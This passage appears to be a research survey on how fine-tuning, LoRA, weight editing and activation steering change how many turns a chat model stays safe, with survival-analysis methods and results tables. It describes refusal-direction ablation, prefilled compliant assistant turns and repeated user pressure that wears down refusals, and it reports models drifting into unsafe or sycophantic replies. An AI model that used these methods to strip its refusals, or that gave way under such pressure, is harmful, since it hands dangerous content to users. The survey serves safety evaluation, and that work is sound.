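# How fine-tuning and model editing change how long a language model stays safe in conversation

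## Background on conversations, fine-tuning and model editing

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation. Part of that training teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Most safety tests send one harmful request and check the first reply. Real conversations last longer, and a model that refuses in its first reply may comply in its fifth, after the user has done little more than ask again. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a conversation's safe-turn count is the number of turns completed before the model's first unsafe reply.

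Many models change after release. Companies train them further on their own documents, and researchers alter their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model computes) or modify their internal states while they run. Any of these changes might raise or lower the safe-turn count, possibly without affecting the safety of the first reply.

### How a chat model processes a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model receives a whole conversation as one such sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training chat models, describes the chat template, a small program that builds this sequence. It joins the messages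 in order and puts marker tokens around each one to show whether it contains the developer's standing instructions or comes from the user or the assistant. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

A language model's weights don't change between turns of a conversation. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, an application resends the earlier messages and replies, followed by the new message. OpenAI can store the transcript for the developer, but the earlier tokens still go in as input and the developer still pays for them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says that the earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. A researcher can therefore write a compliant reply, insert it as the assistant's own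 and see what the model does next.

OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching explains that a server can save the intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a transcript and reuse them on the next request, so the model doesn't have to reprocess everything from scratch. This saves time and money, and new tokens still draw on the full history.

They draw on it through attention, the central operation of the transformer, the neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that chat models generally use. At each token position, the network computes three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V,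 and with $d_k$ as the length of a key, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights for any one position are positive and add up to 1. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Each token can therefore use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

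Suppose a text has two tokens, "cannot" and "help". The query at "help" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the key of "cannot" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key of "help" is (1, 1, 0, 0). The query's dot products with the keys are 4 and 2. Each key has four entries, so we divide by √4 to get scores of 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, the weights are 0.73 for "cannot" and 0.27 for "help". If their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output at "help" is (0.73, 0.27), which is mostly the value of "cannot".

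Adding nine more tokens, each with the same key as "help", while keeping the final query the same lowers the weight on "cannot" to 0.21, although its score has not changed. So an early refusal or instruction can lose weight just because the conversation has grown. Real models may not show this effect, because they run many attention operations in parallel and can learn to give an old instruction a score high enough to keep its influence.

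Attention layers add their output to the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum of the original token's vector and the output of every layer so far. An attention layer copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of the current one, and a feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is therefore an obvious place to look for any drift in a model's state over a conversation.

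A model processes its own earlier replies in the same way as the rest of the transcript. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much those replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model generate its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. The researchers also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in a single message. At least one replacement raised the score in 63.7% of these conversations, though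 most individual replacements made no difference.

Two other studies suggest that earlier mistakes in a conversation can also lead to later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost on multi-turn maths problems when the experimenters left out the models' past replies. In some transcripts, a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong final answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors the experimenters planted in the history, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this.

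All three studies measured how well models do tasks. Their results make it plausible that a similar effect applies to safety, where a partly compliant reply makes the next reply more compliant, but none of the studies tested this.

### How developers and researchers change a model

Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then keeps generating text about senators, gambling law and calendar trivia. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, stop after answering, and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and people can fine-tune either kind of model.

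In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are conversations with good replies. The training program adjusts the weights to make each token of those replies more probable, given everything before it. The loss function is the same as in the original training, but, as Lambert explains, the program masks the user's messages so that the model learns to write replies rather than imitate users. For conversations of several turns, developers can count either the final reply or every assistant reply in the loss. The steps are smaller than in the original training. For example, the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, but it can change every weight in the network, including those that refusals depend on, even if none of the examples concern safety. If the dataset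 contains only single exchanges, it has no examples of good replies later in a conversation.

Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If *r* is the reward model's score, *x* the prompt, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected replies, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_c$ is

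$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chat model then generates replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights towards replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF and DPO can alter the same weights as supervised fine-tuning and likewise leave the architecture as it was. What differs is the signal, since the model now gets examples of what to avoid as well as what to produce.

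LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of carrying out either kind of training. The original weight matrix *W* stays frozen, and training adjusts only an addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as *W* but far fewer numbers to train. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The user can later remove the addition to recover the original model exactly, or merge it into *W* permanently. Although LoRA restricts the form of the change to *W*, the change in behaviour may still be large, and a LoRA addition can weaken refusals just as full fine-tuning can.

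Model editing makes a targeted change to a trained model's weights without an ordinary training run. The editor picks one or a few matrices and calculates an update intended to have a specific effect, such as changing the model's answer to one factual question. Another kind of edit prevents a layer from writing along a chosen direction in activation space. If the unit vector *r* is a refusal direction, which separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers, then replacing the layer's output matrix *W* with $W - rr^{T}W$ prevents the layer from adding anything along *r* to the residual stream. This edit leaves all other weights unchanged, but its effects are harder to contain because every token of every later conversation passes through the edited matrix.

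Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights as they are. The usual form adds a fixed vector *v* to the residual stream at a chosen layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with the number α setting the strength. Researchers often obtain *v* by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Unlike an edit, steering can start at turn 4 and stop at turn 6. But the replies written in between stay in the transcript, so stopping the steering does not put the conversation back where it would have been. Li and colleagues used a close relative of the method on the open model Qwen3-14B. They overwrote the residual stream at one position with the vector from the unedited version of the same conversation, then let the model write on as normal, to see whether this undid the benefit of removing a reply.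 The results were too uncertain to settle the matter.

### Safety over many turns in unmodified models

Safety can fall over a conversation without any of these changes. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because the effects of safety training can partly wear off as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, as it should, but many messages later give a reply that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The statement gives no rates or turn counts. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that new training and policies improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It does not give the rates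 before and after, so readers cannot tell how much decline remains.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline directly over far more turns than most such tests. They tested three open instruct models from different companies, without fine-tuning them, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original request. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

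Salmani and Lewis measure depth in messages, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its fifty-first. For the shorter conversations, they had each side produce two alternatives at every step and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 paths per tree. They built ten trees for each model and request. Following every branch to the fifty-first reply is infeasible, so at that depth they sampled 2,500 individual conversations for each model and request.

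| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The rate of safe replies drops by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. These rates include conversations that had already had an unsafe reply, so they do not form a survival curve. A survival curve would show the share of conversations with no unsafe reply so far, which can only be equal or lower. For Gemma and the medical request, at most 15% of the long conversations can have stayed safe throughout.

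Over the long conversations, the classifier labeled a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies became less safe, which suggests that the user did not simply become more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, though they point out that a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful aim. They do not claim that length alone causes the decline in safety, since the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's past replies all grow together.

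The study also tested only two requests, which is too few to show how common the decline is, and no human checked the classifier's labels. Because the user and assistant share weights, fine-tuning the model and repeating the experiment would change both. A shorter safe-turn count might then only mean that the new user was better at persuasion.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, avoid several of these problems, but their conversations are much shorter. They had another language model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, draft three-turn medical scenarios, and kept 500 after reviewing them with two physicians. In each scenario, a user with a serious condition plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. The user's messages were the same for all eight models and did not adapt to the replies. Across the models, 26.4% of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second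 and 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This share was lowest for Grok 4.3 (24.4%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (96.2%). In a sample of 400 conversations, the automatic judge's labels matched two physicians' final verdicts on 94.3% of the replies.

Here too, the request changes along with the turn number. The follow-up messages rephrase it, for instance as a hypothetical or as a question about what doctors usually prescribe, and some models may be less likely to refuse that version even as an opening message. Still, the two studies together make it hard to attribute the decline to one simulated user or one pair of prompts.

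Jamil and Schmitt's results also give a reason not to judge a changed model by its first reply. When they ranked their eight models by unsafe first replies and again by how often a safe start later went wrong, four of the 28 pairs of models changed order. Something similar can happen between versions of one model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, yet did about as well as Mythos 5 in tests over several turns. Starting safety (the share of conversations in which the first reply is safe) can evidently change separately from the rate of decline afterwards. This raises the question of whether fine-tuning, editing or steering a model makes safety begin to fall earlier or later, or changes how fast it falls.

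## How to count safe turns

A changed model can become less safe in its first reply, in its later replies, or in both, and a single failure rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Medical researchers face the same problem when two treatments leave the same share of patients alive after five years but the deaths come at different times. They use survival analysis, which records whether and when each event happened. The method works for conversations with little change, and several research groups now apply it to language models.

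### Time to the first unsafe reply

If *T* is the turn at which a model gives its first unsafe reply, the safe-turn count is *T* − 1. Later turns don't affect the count, even if the model goes back to refusing, because the user already has the harmful content.

Most tests stop after a fixed number of turns, *H*. If a conversation is still safe at that point, the tester knows only that its count is at least *H*. Statisticians call such a conversation censored. Leaving out censored conversations makes the model look worse than it is, and treating *H* as their true count means assuming that they all fail on the next turn.

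The hazard at turn *t* is the chance that the first unsafe reply comes then, if none has come before:

$$h(t)=\Pr(T=t \mid T\ge t)$$

A conversation is still safe after turn *t* only if it got through every turn up to and including *t*, so the survival curve is a product:

$$S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(u)\bigr)$$

Small risks at each turn can add up to a large risk over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses the standard bound that the chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. With a 1% chance at each of 50 turns, the bound is 50%. If the turns are independent, the actual chance is 39.5%.

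To estimate the survival curve from data, researchers use the Kaplan–Meier formula, which replaces each hazard with an observed share:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{u\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{n_u}\right)$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of conversations that reach turn *u* without an unsafe reply, and $d_u$ is the number of those that fail at turn *u*. If every conversation runs until it fails or reaches turn *H*, the result is the share still safe. The formula matters when some conversations break off early. Suppose that, out of 100 conversations, four fail at turn 1 and four at turn 2, and a server fault then cuts off 12 of the remaining 92. Of the 80 that reach turn 3, four fail. The estimate is 0.96 × 0.958 × 0.95, or 87.4%. Counting the 12 lost conversations as safe would give 88.0%, and discarding them would give 86.4%.

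This assumes that the lost conversations faced the same risk as the others, which is probably true if they were lost to a server fault. The assumption probably fails when a simulated user gives up after a firm refusal, because those conversations are likely to be among the safest. The estimated curve will then be too low.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier formula to conversations of up to ten turns with models that read both images and text. An automatic judge scored each reply for safety from −3 to 3, and a conversation failed at the first score below 2. The threshold is part of the definition of a safe turn, so studies with different thresholds report different quantities.

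The average safe-turn count is unknown when some conversations never fail during the test. Researchers therefore report the restricted mean, the average number of safe turns within the first *H*:

$$R(H)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}S(t)$$

The safe-turn count adds up the share of conversations that complete each turn safely. Standard software may instead calculate the area under the survival curve from time zero, which gives a slightly higher number because it also counts the turn on which a conversation fails.

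### Three models with the same failure rate

Suppose a tester runs 100 five-turn conversations each with an original model and two changed versions of it, X and Y. With the original, four conversations first fail at each turn. With X, 20 first fail at turn 1 and none first fail later. With Y, none fail at turns 1 and 2, then four first fail at turn 3, six at turn 4 and 10 at turn 5.

| | Original | Version X | Version Y |
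|---|---|---|---|
| First failures at turns 1 to 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 6, 10 |
| Still safe after each turn | 96, 92, 88, 84, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 100, 100, 96, 90, 80 |
| Hazard at each turn (%) | 4.0, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.8 | 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4.0, 6.3, 11.1 |
| Conversations with any unsafe reply | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean safe turns within five | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.66 |
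| Starting safety | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| Safe starts that later fail | 16.7% | 0% | 20% |

Reporting "20% unsafe" would suggest that neither change had any effect. A test of the first reply would rank Y best and X worst, but a test of only the later replies in conversations that started safely would reverse that ranking.

The restricted mean combines starting safety with the later decline, and it can be split into the two:

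$$R(H)=S(1)\times\left(1+\sum_{t=2}^{H}\frac{S(t)}{S(1)}\right)$$

The first factor is starting safety, and the second is the mean number of safe turns among conversations that start safely. The product is 0.96 × 4.58 = 4.40 for the original model, 0.80 × 5.00 = 4.00 for X and 1.00 × 4.66 = 4.66 for Y. X therefore averages 0.40 fewer safe turns than the original overall, even though it averages more among conversations that start safely.

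The ranking also depends on where the test stops. If each version kept its turn-five hazard for another five turns, the mean safe turns within ten would be 8.00 for X, 7.86 for the original and 7.51 for Y, the reverse of the order at five turns. Y starts well but gets worse quickly, and a five-turn test ends before this lowers its mean much. So a restricted mean has little meaning without its *H*, and it's better to publish the whole curve.

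A hundred conversations per version is also a small sample. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40-turn gap between X and the original is about −0.07 to 0.87, so the tester couldn't rule out equal means. But the 16-point gap in starting safety is much larger than chance would explain, so looking at the two parts separately can reveal a change that the combined figure leaves in doubt.

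### Other measures and what they leave out

Any-turn failure is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, or 1 − *S*(*H*). It is simple but doesn't show when the first unsafe reply occurred. Last-turn failure is the share of conversations whose final reply is unsafe, so it misses any in which the model gave harmful help and then returned to refusing.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced two more measures for SYCON-Bench, a benchmark that uses scripted five-turn conversations to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to what a user believes or wants. Turn of Flip is meant to be the average turn at which the model first abandons the stance it should hold. Some of the published averages are below 1, which would be impossible if the opening reply counted as turn 1. Turn of Flip therefore seems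 to be the average number of turns completed before the change of stance, much like a restricted mean with *H* = 5, except that the change need not be harmful.

Number of Flip counts how often the model changes sides between consecutive replies:

$$\text{NoF}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\bigl[y^{(t)}\neq y^{(t-1)}\bigr]\right]$$

where $y^{(t)}$ is 1 if the reply at turn *t* holds the expected stance and 0 if it does not. As a measure of safety it can be badly misleading. Suppose that in the example above, every conversation that turns unsafe stays unsafe. Version X then has a Number of Flip of 0, the best possible score, because its 20 failures are unsafe from the first reply and never change. The original scores 0.16 and Y scores 0.20.

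Two other quantities sound like safe-turn counts but have different units. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts how many times a tester must sample replies to one prompt before an unsafe one appears. Each attempt starts afresh, so the chance of an unsafe reply stays the same, whereas in a conversation it can change with every turn. The paper notes that a well-trained model may produce an unsafe reply to a given prompt only about once in a million attempts, so ten attempts will almost never reveal one. Turn counts can also miss rare failures, since 100 conversations without a failure at a given turn are compatible with a hazard of up to about 3%. The tipping point *n\**, from a mathematical theory of when a model's output turns harmful, counts tokens or sentences within the output, not turns.

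### When the hazard changes from turn to turn

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) show in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* that models can differ in when they fail. They gave models a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one. Models took the small reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, including 6.2% of all runs in which they took it at the first step. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant chance of taking it at each step they reached. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 took it mostly near the start, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. The test doesn't measure safety, but the same patterns could appear in safety data, and a rate that counts failure at any turn would hide them.

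To estimate what raised the risk, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i^{T}\beta$$

The term $\alpha_t$ gives each step its own baseline risk, and β measures how far each experimental condition in $X_i$ shifts it. For example, telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65. A researcher could use the same formula to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, with $X_i$ recording the version. In this simple form, the formula assumes that fine-tuning multiplies the odds by the same amount at every turn. To tell whether fine-tuning affected the start of conversations or their later course, the researcher would need to add a term that lets the effect differ between the first turn and later ones.

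Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) provide evidence in *Time-to-Inconsistency* that such effects do vary. They tested nine models on 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. The user then sent up to eight fixed challenges, such as "Are you sure?" and a claim that most people disagree. A conversation failed when the model first moved away from its correct answer. The study numbers its rounds by challenge, so round 1 is the second turn of the conversation. The data cover 36,951 turns.

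The standard tool for such data is the Cox proportional hazards model:

$$h_i(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta^{T}X_i(t)}$$

The baseline $h_0(t)$ may take any shape over time, but a given difference in $X_i$ must multiply the hazard by the same factor, called the hazard ratio, at every turn. The three-model example violates this assumption. Relative to the original, model X has a hazard ratio of 5 at turn 1 and 0 afterwards, while model Y's ratio is 0 for two turns and then climbs from 0.92 to 2.33. Averaging either model's ratios would give a value that matches none of its turns.

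Li, Krishnan and Padman checked the assumption statistically. It failed for the change in meaning from one user message to the next (p = 0.032 in the simpler of two Cox models and 0.021 in the other), and most clearly for terms that let this effect differ between language models (p = 0.003). It held for message length. They then fitted accelerated failure time models, which assume that a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

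$$\log T_i=\mu_i+\sigma\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ depends on the features of the conversation, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation that $\sigma$ scales. The accelerated failure time models and the Cox models were about equally good at ranking which conversations would fail first, but the accelerated failure time models predicted probabilities more accurately. Their average squared error was about 0.18, compared with about 0.34 for the Cox models.

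Part of that gap may come from the scoring. In the last round, the error of one accelerated failure time model drops to 0.000, which would mean it predicted correctly and with near certainty which conversations stay safe to the end. This is unlikely for a model that ranks conversations imperfectly, and the way the scoring handled censored conversations may be the cause. The finding that the effects change over time is based on separate tests, not on these scores.

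The study also reports that abrupt changes in meaning between messages raise the hazard, while the total change over a conversation protects against failure. The second claim is doubtful because the total can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will accumulate more change simply by lasting longer. The paper itself reports a median survival of 4.2 rounds for the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change, compared with 7.8 or more for those it classes as low-risk. Because the challenges are fixed templates, an abrupt change may largely reflect which template the user sent.

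During a conversation, a fitted curve can be used to estimate the risk of failure within the next two rounds, $1-S(t+2)/S(t)$. In a test on 140 conversations, a monitor based on this estimate raised an alarm before 76% of the 88 failures and raised false alarms in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed consistent.

The study measures consistency rather than harm. A model that sticks to a correct chemistry answer under pressure may still comply with a dangerous request. And because every conversation in the data starts with a correct answer, the study doesn't measure how safe a model is at the start of a conversation.

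### A survival curve for medical conversations

TAF-MED, the three-turn medical benchmark from Jamil and Schmitt, measures harm. The published counts for its 4,000 conversations allow a rough survival curve. Its unsafe rates for each turn aren't hazard rates, because they include conversations that had already failed. About 74% of conversations were still free of unsafe replies after the first turn, 34% after the second and 28% after the third. The mean is about 1.4 safe turns out of three.

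Between the second and third turns, the raw rate of unsafe replies drops by only about ten percentage points, but the hazard, which is the share of still-safe conversations that fail at a given turn, falls steeply. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 (53.7%) failed at the second turn. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 (16.6%) failed at the third. Roughly nine in ten of the unsafe third replies came in conversations that already had an unsafe reply. The scenarios that remain after two turns are probably the ones that are easiest for models to refuse, so the drop in the hazard doesn't prove that models return to safer behavior.

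| Model | Unsafe at first turn | Unsafe at last turn | Unsafe at any turn | Safe starts that later fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 12.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 21.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 34.6% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 56.0% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |
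| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 71.0% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

More than a third of Grok 4.3's conversations contained an unsafe reply, but the model would appear to get slightly safer over the conversation if a tester compared only its first and last replies. Across all models, 2,521 conversations had an unsafe reply at the second turn, and 495 of these had a safe reply at the third.

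A model's first replies are still a fairly good guide to whether it stays safe. The rate of unsafe first replies and the rate at which conversations that start safely later fail have a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, and its conversations that started safely failed far more often.

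The last column can mislead when comparing a model before and after a change, because it measures later decline only in scenarios where the model started safely. Llama 4 Maverick started safely in only 219 of 500 scenarios, and these were probably easier than the 371 in which DeepSeek v4 Pro did. Similarly, a fine-tuned model that fails many hard prompts at the first turn would be left with easy ones, so its later decline might look gentle. A fairer comparison of later decline would use only the prompts on which both versions start safely.

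The benchmark has a middle label, "leaky", for replies that reveal relevant medication information without recommending a treatment. Jamil and Schmitt do not count these as unsafe. Counting them would raise any-turn failure from 71.6% to 78.7%. They also found that standardising the sampling settings and output limits changed several models' rates noticeably from an earlier run, so a tester should use the same settings for the original and the changed model.

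### Judges that read a changed model differently

Nearly all of these counts depend on an automatic judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions of a model, they may largely cancel out in the comparison. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested whether they do, and found that fine-tuning a model can change the mistakes the judge makes on it.

Researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, using LoRA and three training runs. They then sent it 291 harmful requests in each language, one request per conversation. Qwen3Guard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. It detected no change in English. The rise in Korean was about as large when the researchers removed all Korean examples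 from the training data.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. So the damage was real, but about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier indicated. One of the researchers also read Korean answers blind and detected no increase. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the classifier measured an increase of 21.1 points, and two of four readers also detected one.

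The classifier also flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests 5.5 percentage points more often than the original model's, which suggests that the style of the answers partly affected its results. This check is imperfect, because the harmless requests were written to look dangerous and a model that refuses less will answer more of them. But among the answers that a human reader marked safe in one reading, the classifier also marked safe 96 of 97 from the original model and only 83 of 89 from the fine-tuned one, so its errors do not cancel out when the two models are compared.

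The same concern applies to repairs. Mixing the original model's refusals into the training data brought the Korean rate down to about 6%, but nobody read those answers, so some of the improvement may come from how the classifier responds to explicit refusal phrases.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested only single turns. The problem could be worse when counting safe turns, because one false alarm ends the count. Suppose neither version of a model ever gives an unsafe reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the original's replies and 4% of the fine-tuned version's. Over ten turns, the measured any-turn failure rate would be 10% for the original and 34% for the fine-tuned version. The mean safe-turn count would appear to fall from 9.5 to 8.0, even though both versions were equally safe.

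Automatic judges can also undercount failures. On the 400 TAF-MED conversations that physicians also labelled, the automatic judge found a failure in at least one turn in 66.0% of conversations, and the physicians in 70.5%. Testers who compare two versions of a model should run the same judge on harmless conversations with each, and have people read a sample of replies from both without knowing which version wrote them.

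### Fixed scripts and users who adapt

With a fixed script, both versions of a model receive the same user messages, so any difference in their counts comes from the models and chance. The conversation histories still differ because each model continues from its own earlier replies. Jamil and Schmitt point out that giving every model the same safe first reply would better isolate how it handles the follow-ups. A tester could do this with an original and a changed model to compare how quickly each becomes less safe from the same start, though neither model would have written that first reply.

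A fixed script moves on to its next prepared message whatever the model replies. A real user who gets half of what they asked for can ask for the other half, so a scripted test may overstate how many turns a model would stay safe with a determined user. Hu and colleagues designed their training method to address this problem by using a second model to adapt each user message to the previous reply.

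Safe-turn counts are harder to compare when the simulated user adapts to the model's replies. Two versions of a model will lead the user into different conversations, so a lower count may reflect chance differences in what the user tried. It helps to keep the simulated user's model, instructions and settings the same for both versions, and to run each opening request many times. Fixed and adaptive tests measure different things, and a drop in the count is more convincing if it appears in both.

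The wording of the user's messages can also change which model looks more resistant. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models a question, an answer the model had already committed to, and one line of pushback, then asked for a new answer. They compared the results with an otherwise identical control without the pushback. On moral questions, the ranking of ten of the models under pushback that stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under pushback that only disputed the answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A safe-turn count measured under one style of pressure may therefore be a poor predictor of the count under another.

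### Flips that are corrections

A model that changes its answer is sometimes correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang showed this with arithmetic problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. When faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51.1 percentage points after subtracting the control. It often redid the calculation in its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any working. An ordinary flip rate would count both models' changes the same way.

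Reversals are similarly ambiguous in safety conversations. A model may refuse a nurse's question about a lethal dose, then answer once the nurse explains that it concerns overdose prevention. Whether that answer is a failure depends on its content and context, but a count of reversals would treat it as a failure either way. Fine-tuning that makes a model better at recognising such cases could increase its reversals without making it less safe. The event in a safe-turn count should therefore be a harmful reply, judged in the context of the whole conversation, and not merely a departure from an earlier refusal.

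The control would also be useful in safety tests. Models sometimes changed their answers when asked again without pushback, and Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems. A safety test could replay each conversation with the user's persuasion removed and the harmful request repeated at the same turn. If the model fails as often in the replay, the persuasion didn't cause the failures, and a change in the safe-turn count after fine-tuning would be poor evidence that the model had become easier to persuade.

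## A formula for when output turns harmful

A safe-turn count doesn't explain why a model's replies turned unsafe when they did, so a developer can't use it to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula that might help. It uses vectors from inside a model to calculate the tipping point *n\**, the number of desirable outputs (tokens or sentences) the model will produce before it switches to undesirable ones. If the formula holds, a developer could compare a model's *n\** before and after a change.

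### How the formula works

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, started from a single attention head, one of the attention operations that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer. They simplified it enough to solve it exactly. Each token's own vector serves as its query, key and value, word order has no effect, and the model always picks the highest-scoring token next.

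That first paper labels good words G and bad words B. The later papers use A for a neutral prompt, B for desirable output and D for undesirable output, as does the rest of this section. The letters can stand for single words or for basins, which are regions of representation space that each hold one class of output. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", "The Earth is round" belongs to basin B and "The Earth is flat" to basin D. Johnson and Huo represent each basin by one vector, the average over a handful of example phrases.

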